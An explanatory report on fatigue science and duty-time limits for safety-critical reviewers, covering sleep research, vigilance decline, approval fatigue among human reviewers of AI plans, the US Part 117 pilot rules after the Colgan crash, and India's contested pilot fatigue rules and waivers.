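# Duty-time limits and fatigue rules for safety-critical reviewers

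## Four kinds of limit, and what tiredness does to people who check for errors

Duty-time limits cap how long a person in a safety-critical job may work before resting. They apply to airline pilots, air traffic controllers and medical residents (doctors in specialist training). A few kinds of inspector work under a related rule that caps the number of items they may check in a day. These rules developed separately and limit different things, but they are all meant to keep tired people from missing something that could harm others.

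In much of this work, a reviewer checks a stream of items or signals, nearly all of them in order, and has to notice the rare one that is wrong and stop it before it does damage. Baggage screeners do this with X-ray images, and air traffic controllers do it when they watch for aircraft that get too close together. A newer group of reviewers does similar work by approving AI plans, which are actions or sequences of actions that an AI system submits to a person before carrying them out. Whether these reviewers need their own limits depends first on how tiredness affects checking. In the main laboratory studies of that question, participants pressed buttons, watched dials and played gambling games. None of them reviewed AI plans, so applying the findings to that work is an inference.

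### What a rule can limit

A rule can limit the length of the duty period, which runs from when a person reports for work until they are released. Waiting and preparation count, so a person who spends three hours on standby and then six hours at a screen has done nine hours of duty.

A rule can also set a minimum rest between duty periods. Rule-makers often adjust this minimum for the time of day, because people sleep badly at the wrong hour even when they badly need sleep. *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* (Åkerstedt, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who had not slept the night before went to bed at 11 a.m. and woke after about four and a half hours. Ten hours off in the daytime therefore provide less rest than ten hours off at night. Duty that runs through the circadian low (roughly 2 to 6 a.m., when the body clock makes alertness lowest) is also more tiring than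 the same hours by day.

Another kind of limit applies to time on task, the unbroken time a person spends checking or monitoring. For air traffic controllers, the regulator counts this as "time on position". A limit on duty alone allows a long duty period to consist of many short stretches on task or a few long ones.

Finally, a rule can set a workload cap, which limits the number of items one person may check in a day. A reviewer who reaches the cap stops for the day, regardless of how many hours they have worked.

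Most limits of these four kinds are prescriptive, meaning that the rule sets a fixed number. An authority may grant one person or a whole industry a waiver, which is permission to exceed that number. In some settings an employer can also replace the number with a fatigue risk management system, a monitored programme by which it shows that its schedules are safe. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition under which the employer must use data, and not just its own judgment, to find and control the risks of fatigue. The employer first tries to reduce fatigue, mainly by making sure that people have had the chance to sleep. Where some fatigue is unavoidable, the employer arranges the work so that a tired person does less harm, for example by having a second person check the critical steps. This second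 measure is harder to apply to reviewers, because the reviewer usually is the second person.

### Hours awake and the body clock

The two-process model is the standard account of why alertness rises and falls. Alexander Borbély of the University of Zurich first presented it around 1980 and looks back on it in *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (2022). Process S is sleep pressure, which rises while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. Process C is the body clock, a cycle of about 24 hours that runs whether or not the person has slept. In the original model, the tendency to fall asleep is the sum of the two.

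Sleep pressure does not climb in a straight line. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, gives the time constants of the 1984 version as 18.2 hours for the rise and 4.2 hours for the fall. If the ceiling is 1, t is the number of hours and S₀ is the level at the start of the stretch, then:

awake: S(t) = 1 − (1 − S₀) · e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S(t) = S₀ · e^(−t/4.2)

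If sleep pressure starts the day at zero, it reaches 36% of its ceiling after 8 hours awake, 58% after 16 hours and 73% after 24, with each hour adding a little less than the one before. People who plan long shifts can't rely on this slowing alone, because the body clock also affects sleepiness. A reviewer who gets up at 8 a.m. has been awake for 20 hours by 4 the next morning, when the clock is near its low, so both processes push towards sleep. By 10 a.m. sleep pressure is higher still, but the reviewer may well feel better, entirely because the clock has turned.

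Dijk reviewed forty years of human experiments on the model, keeping its core and correcting some of the details. Two of the corrections matter for shift work. The data show that the daily drive for wakefulness is strongest in the evening, not in the afternoon as early versions of the model had it. The two processes also change each other's effects rather than simply adding up. A person at the end of a long day may therefore feel capable at 9 p.m., when the body clock is strongly promoting wakefulness, and be much worse a few hours later.

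Sleep restriction, long hours awake and a bad phase of the body clock can together slow reactions greatly. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* reports reaction times from a laboratory study in which one group lived for three weeks on cycles of almost 33 hours awake and 10 hours for sleep. When this group had not been up long and the body clock favoured waking, they took 297 milliseconds on average to respond to a signal, compared with 306 for a group without the sleep restriction, so a test at that time would not have shown that they were impaired. When long hours awake coincided with the bad phase of the clock, the sleep-restricted group took 2,614 milliseconds and the comparison group took 571.

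Van Dongen and Hursh, in *Fatigue, Performance, Errors, and Accidents*, note that the daily rhythm in performance is associated with a daily rhythm in accident and injury rates. The association does not establish that alertness is the cause, because much else differs between a workplace at noon and the same workplace at 4 a.m.

### The half hour after a nap

Neither of Borbély's processes covers the first minutes after waking, so Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard added a term for sleep inertia in their three-process model. Sleep inertia is a temporary impairment that everyone experiences between sleep and full wakefulness. According to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, it typically lasts 15 to 30 minutes, though some studies found that performance took two hours to settle. It impairs abilities including vigilance, visual search, logical reasoning and decision making, which together make up most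 of a reviewer's job.

Kovac and colleagues explain that the impairment is worst when a person wakes in the small hours, wakes from deep sleep or was already short of sleep. A nap on a night shift can easily meet all three conditions. They mention a crash in which 158 people died after the captain napped in the cockpit, without following the standard procedure for such rest, and then took control. *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* reports a milder effect in its control group on the morning after a recovery night. Compared with 55 minutes after waking, people had on average 2.0 more lapses at five minutes and 1.3 more at twenty minutes, where a lapse is a response slower than half a second in a test of sustained attention.

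Naps can still help. The meta-analysis *Effects of a Short Daytime Nap on the Cognitive Performance* found benefits mainly between 30 and 120 minutes after waking, with variable results before that. It recommends naps of 20 to 30 minutes, taken away from the low point of the body clock. A rule needs a gap between the nap and the work. Kovac and colleagues suggest either a 30-minute delay or staggering naps so that one person is always awake to take the critical tasks.

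### Sleep debt that people stop noticing

Outside the laboratory, people who lose sleep usually sleep too little for many nights in a row and seldom go without sleep altogether. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) studied both patterns in two experiments with 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each person to 8, 6 or 4 hours in bed a night for 14 days and allowed no other sleep. In the other, people stayed awake for three nights in a row. Both experiments began with three normal days and ended with three days of recovery.

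People limited to 4 or 6 hours a night kept getting worse at every task as the days passed, and those on 4 hours declined more. By the end, people on 6 hours or less had deficits as large as those after up to two nights without sleep. Across all conditions, lapses rose almost in proportion to the total hours a person had spent awake beyond 15.84 a day. Spending 6 hours in bed leaves at least 18 hours awake, about 2.2 above that threshold, which adds up to about 30 excess hours over 14 days. The same total is about 58 hours for people who spend 4 hours in bed and about 2 for those who spend 8.

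Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness jumped after the first short nights and then rose only slightly, even as their performance kept getting worse. The ratings also did not differ significantly between the people on 6 hours and the people on 4. This is a problem for any employer who relies on staff to report that they are unfit for duty.

The finding is also contested, at least in its general form. Åkerstedt quotes the sleep researcher Jim Horne's view that "people know when they are sleepy" and largely agrees, based on his own field studies. He and his colleagues found self-ratings to be by far the most sensitive indicator of failing performance, particularly in driving. Their scale runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and drivers who rated themselves at 9 on a country road had a 25% risk of crossing a lane marking within the next five minutes. Both sets of findings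 can be right, because the drivers were at the far end of the scale during a night at the wheel, while Van Dongen's volunteers lost a few hours of sleep each night for two weeks. A reviewer who reports being very sleepy should probably stop work, but an employer can't rely much on a reviewer's report of feeling fine after ten short nights.

Short trials of a schedule can mislead in the same way. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared a 5-hour sleep schedule with a 6.5-hour one. During the first week, lapses increased at almost the same rate in both groups, with slopes of 1.78 and 1.77. In the second week, the slope was 4.75 for the 5-hour group and 1.90 for the 6.5-hour group. A one-week trial would have made the two schedules look equally demanding.

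The two-process model does poorly at predicting the effects of repeated short nights. In its equations, 6 hours of sleep leave 24% of the evening's sleep pressure and 8 hours leave 15%, a small difference. The model's physiological measure of sleep pressure is slow-wave activity, the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Dijk reports that this activity had risen by only 6% after seven nights of 6 hours. It levelled off within a few nights, as the model predicts, but daytime performance kept declining. After such a stretch, slow-wave activity returns to normal in one night, but some brain functions may take several days. This is a reason to have weekly or monthly limits as well as daily ones.

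People also differ in how much sleep loss impairs them, so any single limit will be stricter than some reviewers need and too loose for others. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that this vulnerability behaves like a trait, with the same people suffering more each time.

### What the comparison with alcohol measures

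In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, Dawson and Reid (1997) compared how much fatigue from long hours awake and alcohol each reduced performance, and concluded that moderate fatigue impairs people more than the legally prohibited level of alcohol. Lamond and Dawson ran a similar comparison in 1999 with 22 healthy people aged 19 to 26, who stayed awake for 28 hours in one condition and drank up to a blood alcohol concentration of 0.10% in another. Performance fell with hours awake on four of six measures, and it took roughly 20 to 25 hours awake to match the effect of 0.10%, depending on the task. People who cite the two papers together usually equate 17 to 25 hours awake with blood alcohol levels of 0.05% to 0.10%.

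The comparison is a good warning, but Dawson and Reid matched only psychomotor performance, meaning how well people coordinate what they perceive with what they do. That matters for steering a car. Approving a plan involves reading it, working out its likely effects and deciding whether they are acceptable. The comparison does not show that a person 17 hours awake does this as badly as a person who has been drinking.

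The exchange rate between alcohol and lost sleep varies even among simple measures. *Ethanol and sleep loss* compared doses of the two in the same people. For the time they took to fall asleep during the day, an hour of lost sleep had 2.7 times the effect of a gram of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. For reaction time, the two effects were equal. No single number of drinks corresponds to a night of lost sleep, so basing a duty limit on one would overstate the evidence.

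The evidence on judgment is thinner and more mixed. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a scoping review, found that 16 of its 25 articles linked partial or total sleep loss to poorer decisions. This count shows little more than a tendency, because it gives small and large studies the same weight and doesn't measure the size of the effect. Two individual studies are more informative. In one, people took more risks in a card game and a mosaic task after several short nights, but a single night without sleep made no significant difference. In the other, several short nights harmed people's ability to combine several sources of information when judging probabilities more than total sleep deprivation did. Reviewing plans requires a similar ability, though a laboratory puzzle about odds is very different from a plan with consequences.

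Sleep loss impairs some kinds of thinking more than others. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* reports this from earlier studies, and adds that sleep loss lowers metabolism in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in judgment. In the sleep-restriction experiments that Dijk describes, alertness and attention deteriorated more than working memory. A tired reviewer may therefore follow an argument well once they are attending to it, and the greater danger is that they will overlook a line that needs checking.

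### The decline over a watch

People also miss things when they have slept well. During the Second World War, radar operators worked long shifts and missed many targets after a fairly short time at the screen. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the results in 1948 as *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*. He built a simplified task called the clock test, in which a person spends two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reports the occasional double step.

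In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour, which was most of the total decline, and then fell more gradually. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement, and later researchers have found it repeatedly. Mackworth also found it with sounds, so tired eyes cannot be the whole explanation. Two hours is short by the standards of any duty limit. Field studies of baggage screeners and radiologists offer evidence on whether accuracy declines in the same way during real inspection work.

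Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may see as well as before but grow more reluctant to report anything because there has so rarely been anything to report. Rest should help if perception is failing, but it may not help someone who has learned to expect nothing.

### Three causes of a missed error

A reviewer may let a bad item through because of sleepiness, a long unbroken stretch at the task, or approval fatigue. In approval fatigue, a person who has seen many routine requests, nearly all of them harmless, begins to approve without reading. This habit has little to do with sleepiness or time at the task, and it can set in during the first hour of a shift in somebody who slept for eight hours. Nobody in the sleep experiments or the clock test had to approve anything, so those studies did not measure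 it. The nearest evidence comes from tests of decision fatigue and from people who approve the actions of AI agents.

The causes need different limits. Shorter duty and longer rest, adjusted for the time of day, reduce sleepiness, but they do not help a rested person who has been staring at the same screen for 50 minutes and needs a break or a change of task. A break does not make up for two weeks of short nights, and someone who sleeps during it may perform worse for half an hour afterward. A cap on items per day does not protect against sleepiness if the employer schedules those items for 4 a.m.

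However, sleepiness and time on task make each other's effects worse. In a 1969 experiment, Donnell had people do sums for an hour after 32 or 64 hours without sleep. Their accuracy fell measurably below normal after 50 minutes in the 32-hour condition, but within ten minutes in the 64-hour condition. Åkerstedt found that time on task also increases sleepiness. Among drivers on French motorways, time at the wheel added a point or two to sleepiness ratings, even after he adjusted for the hour of the night and the time awake. A stretch of work that is safe at noon may be too long at 4 a.m., which is a reason to set shorter limits at night instead of one limit for the whole day.

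Limiting hours of any kind doesn't address approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. A reviewer can sleep well, work a six-hour day, take every break and still approve the four-hundredth request unread. A workload cap comes closest to addressing the cause because it limits the number of requests, but it doesn't change the mix. If almost all the requests are routine, a reviewer can form the habit well below the daily maximum. The other remedy is to change escalation, the practice of sending a proposed AI action to a human reviewer instead of letting it run. If the system escalates fewer harmless actions, reviewers have fewer chances to learn that reading requests is usually unnecessary.

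## Airline pilots: flight duty periods in the United States and India

Duty limits for airline pilots are mainly meant to keep pilots from flying while sleepy. The American rules shorten the working day of pilots who start at night or make many flights, require a minimum rest before each duty, and forbid pilots to fly when they are too tired to fly safely. India published stricter limits on night flying in January 2024, but its airlines are still allowed to exceed some of them. Both regulators have had to weigh the evidence on fatigue against what the limits cost the airlines.

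### What investigators concluded about Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing 50 people. Shortly before the stall, the stick shaker had vibrated the control column to warn that the wing was about to lose lift. The captain should have pushed the column forward to regain speed, but he pulled it back.

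NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) lists the 46 conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. Several concern monitoring. The instruments showed that the aircraft was getting too slow while the pilots still had time to correct it, but neither responded. The NTSB named the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their breach of the rule against unrelated conversation at critical stages of a flight, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for managing airspeed in icing conditions.

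The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots in the Colgan crash, but it could not determine how badly, or how much the impairment had contributed to their mistakes. It did not list fatigue as a cause or a contributing factor. AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash* reports that the board members split over whether to call it a contributing factor.

The evidence on whether fatigue contributed to the crash was mixed. According to the NTSB staff presentation *Fatigue and Commuting*, the captain had spent the night in the airline's crew room and had used a company computer at 3:10 a.m., and the crash happened at his normal bedtime. The first officer had commuted across the country overnight, sleeping on aircraft and then in the crew room. However, the pilots had not performed consistently badly during the flight, and rested pilots could have made the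 same errors.

According to the same presentation, flight and duty time was "not issue in this accident". The problem was where and when the pilots had slept before work. The board criticised them for spending their last rest period in an unsuitable place, and criticised Colgan for doing too little about fatigue at a base where most of its pilots commuted. The crash led to a rule about hours, even though a stricter cap on hours would not have given either pilot a better night's sleep.

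### From the crash to a new law

The NTSB had kept fatigue on its list of most wanted safety improvements since 1990. An earlier crash, in October 2004, made a clearer case for duty limits. A Corporate Airlines aircraft hit trees on its approach to Kirksville, Missouri, killing both pilots and 11 of the 13 passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, recounts in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) that the NTSB concluded fatigue had probably contributed to the pilots' performance and decisions. The NTSB pointed to a short overnight rest, an early start, the number of flights and a long, demanding day, all of which a duty rule can address.

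The Colgan crash prompted Congress to act on pilot fatigue. *Senate Hearing 111-605* records the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on aviation safety one year after the crash. In August 2010, a law required the FAA to limit pilots' flight and duty hours to address fatigue, with 180 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. The FAA published the final rule in January 2012, about five months late, and it took effect two years later.

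According to the FAA, the old rules effectively let airlines keep pilots on duty for 16 hours at any time of day. Airlines regularly cut the required nine hours of rest, and pilots spent part of what remained travelling to and from hotels. Some airlines also exceeded the limits by running flights under a different part of the regulations. In one such case, a crew of three was short of rest after a demanding round trip to Europe. All three died while attempting to take off from Kansas City with one of their four engines out, to ferry the aircraft for maintenance.

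The FAA relied on accident statistics to justify a lower ceiling. Folkard and Tucker's 2003 review of shift work found that accident risk rises at an increasing rate after eight or nine hours and is more than twice as high in the 12th hour as in the eighth. The FAA acknowledged that studies of truck drivers had found a slower rise. For aviation, it cited a 2003 study by Jeffrey Goode that compared pilots in accidents with pilots in general. Duty periods of 10 to 12 hours were 1.7 times as common among the accident pilots, and periods of 13 hours or more were over five and a half times as common.

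Goode's numbers are the most relevant of these, but they compare shares of duty periods and can't separate the length of the day from factors that tend to come with it, such as a late hour or more landings. Accidents and very long duties are both rare, so the largest ratio is probably based on few cases. The statistics support a limit somewhere below 16 hours, but they don't single out the specific limits the FAA chose.

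### Flight time, flight duty periods and Table B

The new limits are in Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements*, 2022). They limit flight time, which is roughly the time a pilot spends at the controls, separately from the flight duty period. With the minimum crew, pilots may fly for up to nine hours if they report between 5 a.m. and 7:59 p.m., and up to eight hours if they report at any other time.

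A flight duty period begins when the pilot has to report for work that includes a flight and ends when the aircraft parks after the last flight. It includes preparation, gaps between flights and standby at the airport before a flight, so it is much longer than the time spent flying. It is slightly shorter than the whole duty period, because work after the aircraft has parked counts as duty but not as flight duty.

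The maximum flight duty period depends on when a pilot starts and how many flights are on the schedule. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, from the government's continuously updated online edition, gives these limits in hours for a minimum crew, by the local time to which the pilots' body clocks have adjusted:

| Start of duty | 1 flight | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
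| 00:00–03:59 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 04:00–04:59 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 05:00–05:59 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 06:00–06:59 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 12:00–12:59 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12.5 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 13:00–16:59 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 17:00–21:59 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
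| 22:00–22:59 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 23:00–23:59 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The start time matters because of the circadian low. The number of flights matters because each one adds a take-off and a landing, which the FAA regards as the most demanding and most safety-critical stages. The number of flights is a crude measure of workload, but using it means that seven short flights count as harder than one long flight of the same total length.

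Table B allows a pilot who reports at 08:00 for two flights 14 hours of duty, so the aircraft must be parked by 22:00. The pilot may fly for nine of those hours, which leaves five for preparation, turnarounds and waiting. A pilot who reports at 23:30 for two flights gets 10 hours, ending at 09:30, and may fly for eight of them. The night duty is four hours shorter but allows only one hour less flying, so it leaves two hours for everything else instead of five.

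For some late starts, the table also in effect sets a latest finishing time. With two flights, a duty may last 12 hours if it starts at 21:30, 11 if it starts at 22:30, 10 if it starts at 23:30 and nine if it starts at 00:30, so all four must end by 09:30. All four duties still run through the circadian low.

The limits in Table B also don't depend on how long a pilot has been awake before reporting. A pilot who gets up at 8 a.m., does not nap and reports at 23:30 will have been awake for 25 and a half hours when a full-length duty ends. That is long enough to impair performance as much as alcohol did in Lamond and Dawson's laboratory tests. The limits are safe only if pilots sleep during the day before a night duty, and the regulator has no direct way to make them do so.

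Part 117 makes a small adjustment for jet lag. If a pilot has not yet adapted to local time, the limit falls by 30 minutes, and the start time is measured in local time at the place where the pilot was last adapted. A pilot counts as adapted after 72 hours in a new region or 36 consecutive hours off duty. Sleep specialists had told the FAA's advisory committee of pilots, airlines and scientists that the body clock shifts by about an hour a day, so adapting after a flight from the east coast to Britain would take at least five days. The committee unanimously rejected that conclusion based on its members' experience, and the FAA accepted the committee's view.

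Airlines can schedule longer duties by carrying extra pilots who take turns sleeping. With four pilots, proper bunks and a start between 07:00 and 12:59, the maximum is 19 hours. The pilot who will land the aircraft must have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty, and the pilot who monitors the landing must have 90 minutes. Part 117 sets no minimum gap between waking and returning to the controls, although people are often impaired for the first half hour after a nap.

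### Rest, weekly totals and extra hours

Before any flight duty, a pilot must have at least 10 consecutive hours of rest, counted from release from duty, including eight uninterrupted hours in which the pilot could sleep. Travel to a hotel or home may take up the other two. The minimum is the same for day and night rest, even though people sleep less well by day. The proposed rule had required nine hours, counted from the pilot's arrival at the place of rest. The final rule is simpler to check because the airline knows when it released the pilot.

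Part 117 also has limits for longer stretches:

- Flight duty may total 60 hours in any 168 consecutive hours (a week) and 190 hours in any 672 (four weeks).
- Flight time may total 100 hours in four weeks and 1,000 hours in 365 days.
- A pilot must have had 30 consecutive hours free of all duty within the week before any flight duty.
- A pilot may work no more than three nights in a row through the circadian low, or five if the airline provides at least two hours for sleep in suitable accommodation during each duty.

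The weekly limit prevents airlines from scheduling the longest days often. Four 14-hour duties total 56 hours, and a fifth would exceed the limit. Over four weeks, the average can't exceed 47.5 hours a week. These caps are meant to limit sleep debt. The limit on consecutive nights has weaker evidence behind it, because the FAA based it on computer models of performance in people who work through the circadian low and sleep by day.

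If something unforeseen happens before take-off, such as a storm or a broken part, the captain and the airline may together extend the flight duty period by up to two hours. The pilot who starts at 08:00 could then work until midnight, and the pilot who starts at 23:30 could work until 11:30. An extension of more than half an hour is allowed only once before the pilot's next 30-hour break, and it may not exceed the weekly or four-week limits. The airline must report such an extension to the FAA within 10 days. If the cause was within the airline's control, the airline must also describe how it will prevent a repeat and make those changes within 30 days of the extended duty.

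After take-off, pilots may exceed the limit by as much as they need to land safely, but the airline must report the overrun. This procedure makes it harder for airlines to plan schedules that depend on extensions, and it gives the regulator a record to examine. A two-hour extension brings the longest day to 16 hours, which the FAA had called unsafe. The FAA acknowledged this but argued that the 14-hour base limit applies only when pilots are naturally most alert.

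### Refusing unfit duty

Part 117 makes both the pilot and the airline responsible for ensuring that exhausted pilots do not fly. Pilots must report rested and state before each flight that they are fit for duty. A pilot who arrives too tired to fly safely may not accept the assignment, and the airline may not give it. If a pilot reports during a duty being too tired to continue, the airline must not allow it.

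The FAA originally wanted airlines to evaluate their pilots' fitness independently. It dropped this requirement after industry comments because it concluded that several such proposals were too costly or impractical. The remaining rules depend heavily on pilots' judgment of their own condition, which Van Dongen and colleagues found unreliable after many short nights. The fixed limits protect passengers when pilots wrongly declare themselves fit.

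Part 117 deals with commuting almost entirely through this part of the rule. Travel that the airline does not require is not duty, so a first officer today could cross the country overnight before reporting, as Colgan's did. The FAA's guidance, *Fitness for Duty* (2012), explains how commuting can cause fatigue. A pilot who realises that the required rest won't allow eight uninterrupted hours for sleep must tell the airline and may not report until after a proper rest. This requirement is the closest Part 117 comes to addressing the problem that investigators found at Colgan, and it works only if pilots speak up.

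Under Part 117, an airline may exceed any of the limits if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system that the airline has shown to be at least as safe as the limit it replaces. The system must include a fatigue policy, training, a way for staff to report fatigue, monitoring of crews, a process for reporting incidents and an evaluation of how well the system works. The NTSB saw promise in such systems but wanted them to supplement fixed limits, not replace them.

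### Why cargo pilots are exempt

In 2010 the FAA proposed covering cargo flights as well as passenger flights, reasoning that the causes of fatigue are universal, but its final rule excluded all-cargo operations. Cargo airlines may opt in, but only for whole categories of their flights, so that they can't pick the rule that suits each trip. Otherwise the older regulations still apply to their pilots, allowing duties of 16 hours with a minimum crew and 30 hours with extra pilots, at any time of day. The FAA described duties of these lengths as "almost always unsafe for passenger operations".

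Cargo airlines had argued that their work was different because they fly at night and around the world, customers set their schedules, and their pilots fly fewer total hours than passenger pilots. Many companies let pilots sleep while workers sort the freight, and had spent millions of dollars on sleeping facilities. They also pointed out that a cargo crash mainly destroys property. Pilots' unions and the NTSB replied that pilots get equally tired whether they carry passengers or freight, and the NTSB saw no scientific basis for allowing some groups longer hours.

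The FAA excluded cargo airlines from the rule because of its cost-benefit analysis. It estimated that the rule would cost them $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo accident would be worth between $20.35 million and $32.55 million, depending on how many crew members were aboard. The same limits could save far more lives per accident on passenger flights, but costs and benefits were close even there. The FAA put the cost at $390 million over ten years and the benefits at $376 million in its base case and $716 million in its high case. It relied on unquantified benefits to make up the difference in the base case.

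The Independent Pilots Association, a pilots' union, challenged the exclusion in court in December 2011. While preparing its defence, the FAA found errors in its cargo figures and asked the court to pause the case. A notice in the Federal Register (2014), the government's official journal, put the corrected cost at about $452 million and the benefits at between $3 million and $10 million. The cost was therefore 45 to 150 times the benefit, up from roughly 9 to 15 times in the original analysis. The FAA left the rule unchanged.

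Three unions also argued that the FAA had no right to consider cost. Congress had told it to use the best available scientific information and had listed factors to examine, such as time of day, number of landings and time zones, without mentioning cost. The list ended with any other matter the head of the agency considered appropriate, but the Independent Pilots Association thought this phrase too weak to let cost override science and safety. The airlines answered that the FAA had long used cost-benefit analysis, that an executive order required it, and that only an explicit ban in the law could rule it out. In the Federal Register notice, the FAA sided with the airlines and added that every president since 1981 had required such analysis for major rules.

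The FAA excluded cargo pilots because fewer people die when they crash. The exclusion doesn't imply that cargo pilots cope better with long nights. Under this method, whether a job gets a duty limit depends on how much harm a mistake could do and what the limit would cost, as well as how tired the workers become.

### European limits

The American advisory committee looked at British limits and at proposals from the European Union's aviation regulator when it drew up its options in 2009. The European rules now in force also set a maximum flight duty period by start time and number of flights. A two-flight duty may last 13 hours if it starts at 08:00, an hour less than in the United States, and 11 hours if it starts at 23:30, an hour more than in the United States. The European regulator evaluated its limits and reported in 2019 that crews were more likely to be highly fatigued on night duties,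 which suggests that legal night schedules can still leave pilots very tired.

### India's rules and the IndiGo cancellations

Indian pilots spent more than a decade trying to get stricter limits. The effort began in 2012, when their associations asked the Delhi High Court for fatigue rules in line with international practice, according to the Hindustan Times editorial *Hold the line on pilot rest*. According to the same editorial, investigators named fatigue among the causes of the 2010 Air India Express crash at Mangaluru, which killed 158 people. The regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), issued new rules on 8 January 2024. The court closed the case in April 2025, after the DGCA committed to introducing the rules in stages.

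Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* reports that 15 of the 22 clauses in India's new rules applied from 1 July 2025, and that the other seven, mostly about night flying, were due on 1 November. According to The Free Press Journal, the new rules extend the definition of night by an hour, to run from midnight to 6 a.m. They allow a pilot no more than two landings in that window and in many cases limit the duty to 10 hours. The extra hour covers the end of the circadian low, when many overnight flights arrive.

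In November, airlines were already asking for changes to the rules. IndiGo wanted the period defined as night to end at 5 a.m. In December it ran short of crew and cancelled thousands of flights. Cancellations across the industry affected more than 1.04 million passengers that month, over 93% of them IndiGo's, and IndiGo's share of the domestic market fell from 63.6% to 59.6%.

IndiGo was so large that any trouble there would have dominated the national figures, but its share of the affected passengers was far higher than its share of the market, and the other airlines had faced the same timetable. This suggests IndiGo's planning was a large part of the problem, though it doesn't prove that the other airlines met the limits easily.

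The DGCA exempted IndiGo from several provisions until 10 February 2026 and later fined it 222 million rupees (22.2 crore). The DGCA also deferred the second phase for every airline, so competitors that had hired enough pilots in time gained nothing from it. A one-time relaxation was due to end on 30 April 2026, but before then a conflict in West Asia raised fuel prices and forced airlines onto longer routes, and the DGCA approved further waivers until 31 October. It has since extended those to 31 March 2027, which The Free Press Journal counts as the third extension.

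The waivers partly relax the night limits by letting a pilot make up to three landings instead of two during certain periods, including midnight to 1:55 a.m. and 5 to 6 a.m. Airlines that use this option must meet conditions, including a rest twice as long as the duty. The permitted periods avoid the middle of the circadian low, but a third landing is still an extra demanding task at night, and a long rest afterwards cannot make the pilot more alert during the duty.

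### The argument over the waivers

The airlines make their case through their trade body, the Federation of Indian Airlines, which cites expensive fuel, closed airspace, longer routes, higher crew costs and a weaker rupee. It estimates that the full rules could require about 25% more pilots, at a time when recruitment has slowed. Airlines can't fill that gap quickly, because new pilots need training before they can fly passengers. If the estimate is right, enforcing the rules immediately would mean fewer flights.

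Pilots' groups dispute the shortage. At a meeting with the DGCA in July 2026, they argued that IndiGo and Air India already had enough pilots to follow the second phase without waivers, and that airlines had ample time to hire and change their schedules. They also asked the DGCA to restore a clause that stops airlines from counting leave as weekly rest, since pilots need the weekly break to recover from accumulated fatigue. The DGCA told them to submit their views to an internal committee, which is examining the existing waivers but not considering changes to the rules.

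The largest of these groups, the Federation of Indian Pilots, wrote to the aviation minister on 21 October demanding that he withdraw the latest extension. The New Indian Express' *Pilot body asks Aviation Ministry to withdraw five-month extension given to airlines* lists nine requests in the letter, including independent checks on the number of available pilots and independent assessments of fatigue risk. The Tribune's *Pilots' body seeks withdrawal of flight duty time relaxations, questions DGCA decision* reports that the federation also wants the DGCA to disclose its legal authority for the waivers. The federation did not call the extension unlawful, but a contempt petition over how the DGCA has carried out the court's order is still pending.

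Independent staffing figures for each airline would settle much of this dispute. The 25% estimate comes from companies that would have to pay for the extra pilots, while organisations whose members would get more rest say there are already enough. A real shortage at one airline would also not justify a waiver for all of them, which is one of the federation's main objections.

Longer routes are a poor argument for relaxing the rules. They raise costs, but as the Hindustan Times editorial points out, they also lengthen duties, so pilots need the limits more. The editorial also cites a 2018 Delhi High Court ruling that a lack of staff can't justify overworking pilots, and recommends that an airline without enough crew fly a smaller schedule.

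Some of the pilots' evidence is weak too. IANS's *Pilots' body seeks withdrawal of FDTL dispensations, cites 6 on-duty deaths* (2026) reports that the federation linked the deaths of six pilots on duty in three years to long hours and poor rest. This figure isn't evidence about fatigue without the causes of death or the number of deaths expected among pilots of the same ages. Mishra, writing in Hindi for Jagran, reports surveys in which about 66% of Indian pilots admitted to dozing off unintentionally in the cockpit. This is more relevant, but it doesn't show how often they dozed off or whether the second phase of the rules would have prevented it.

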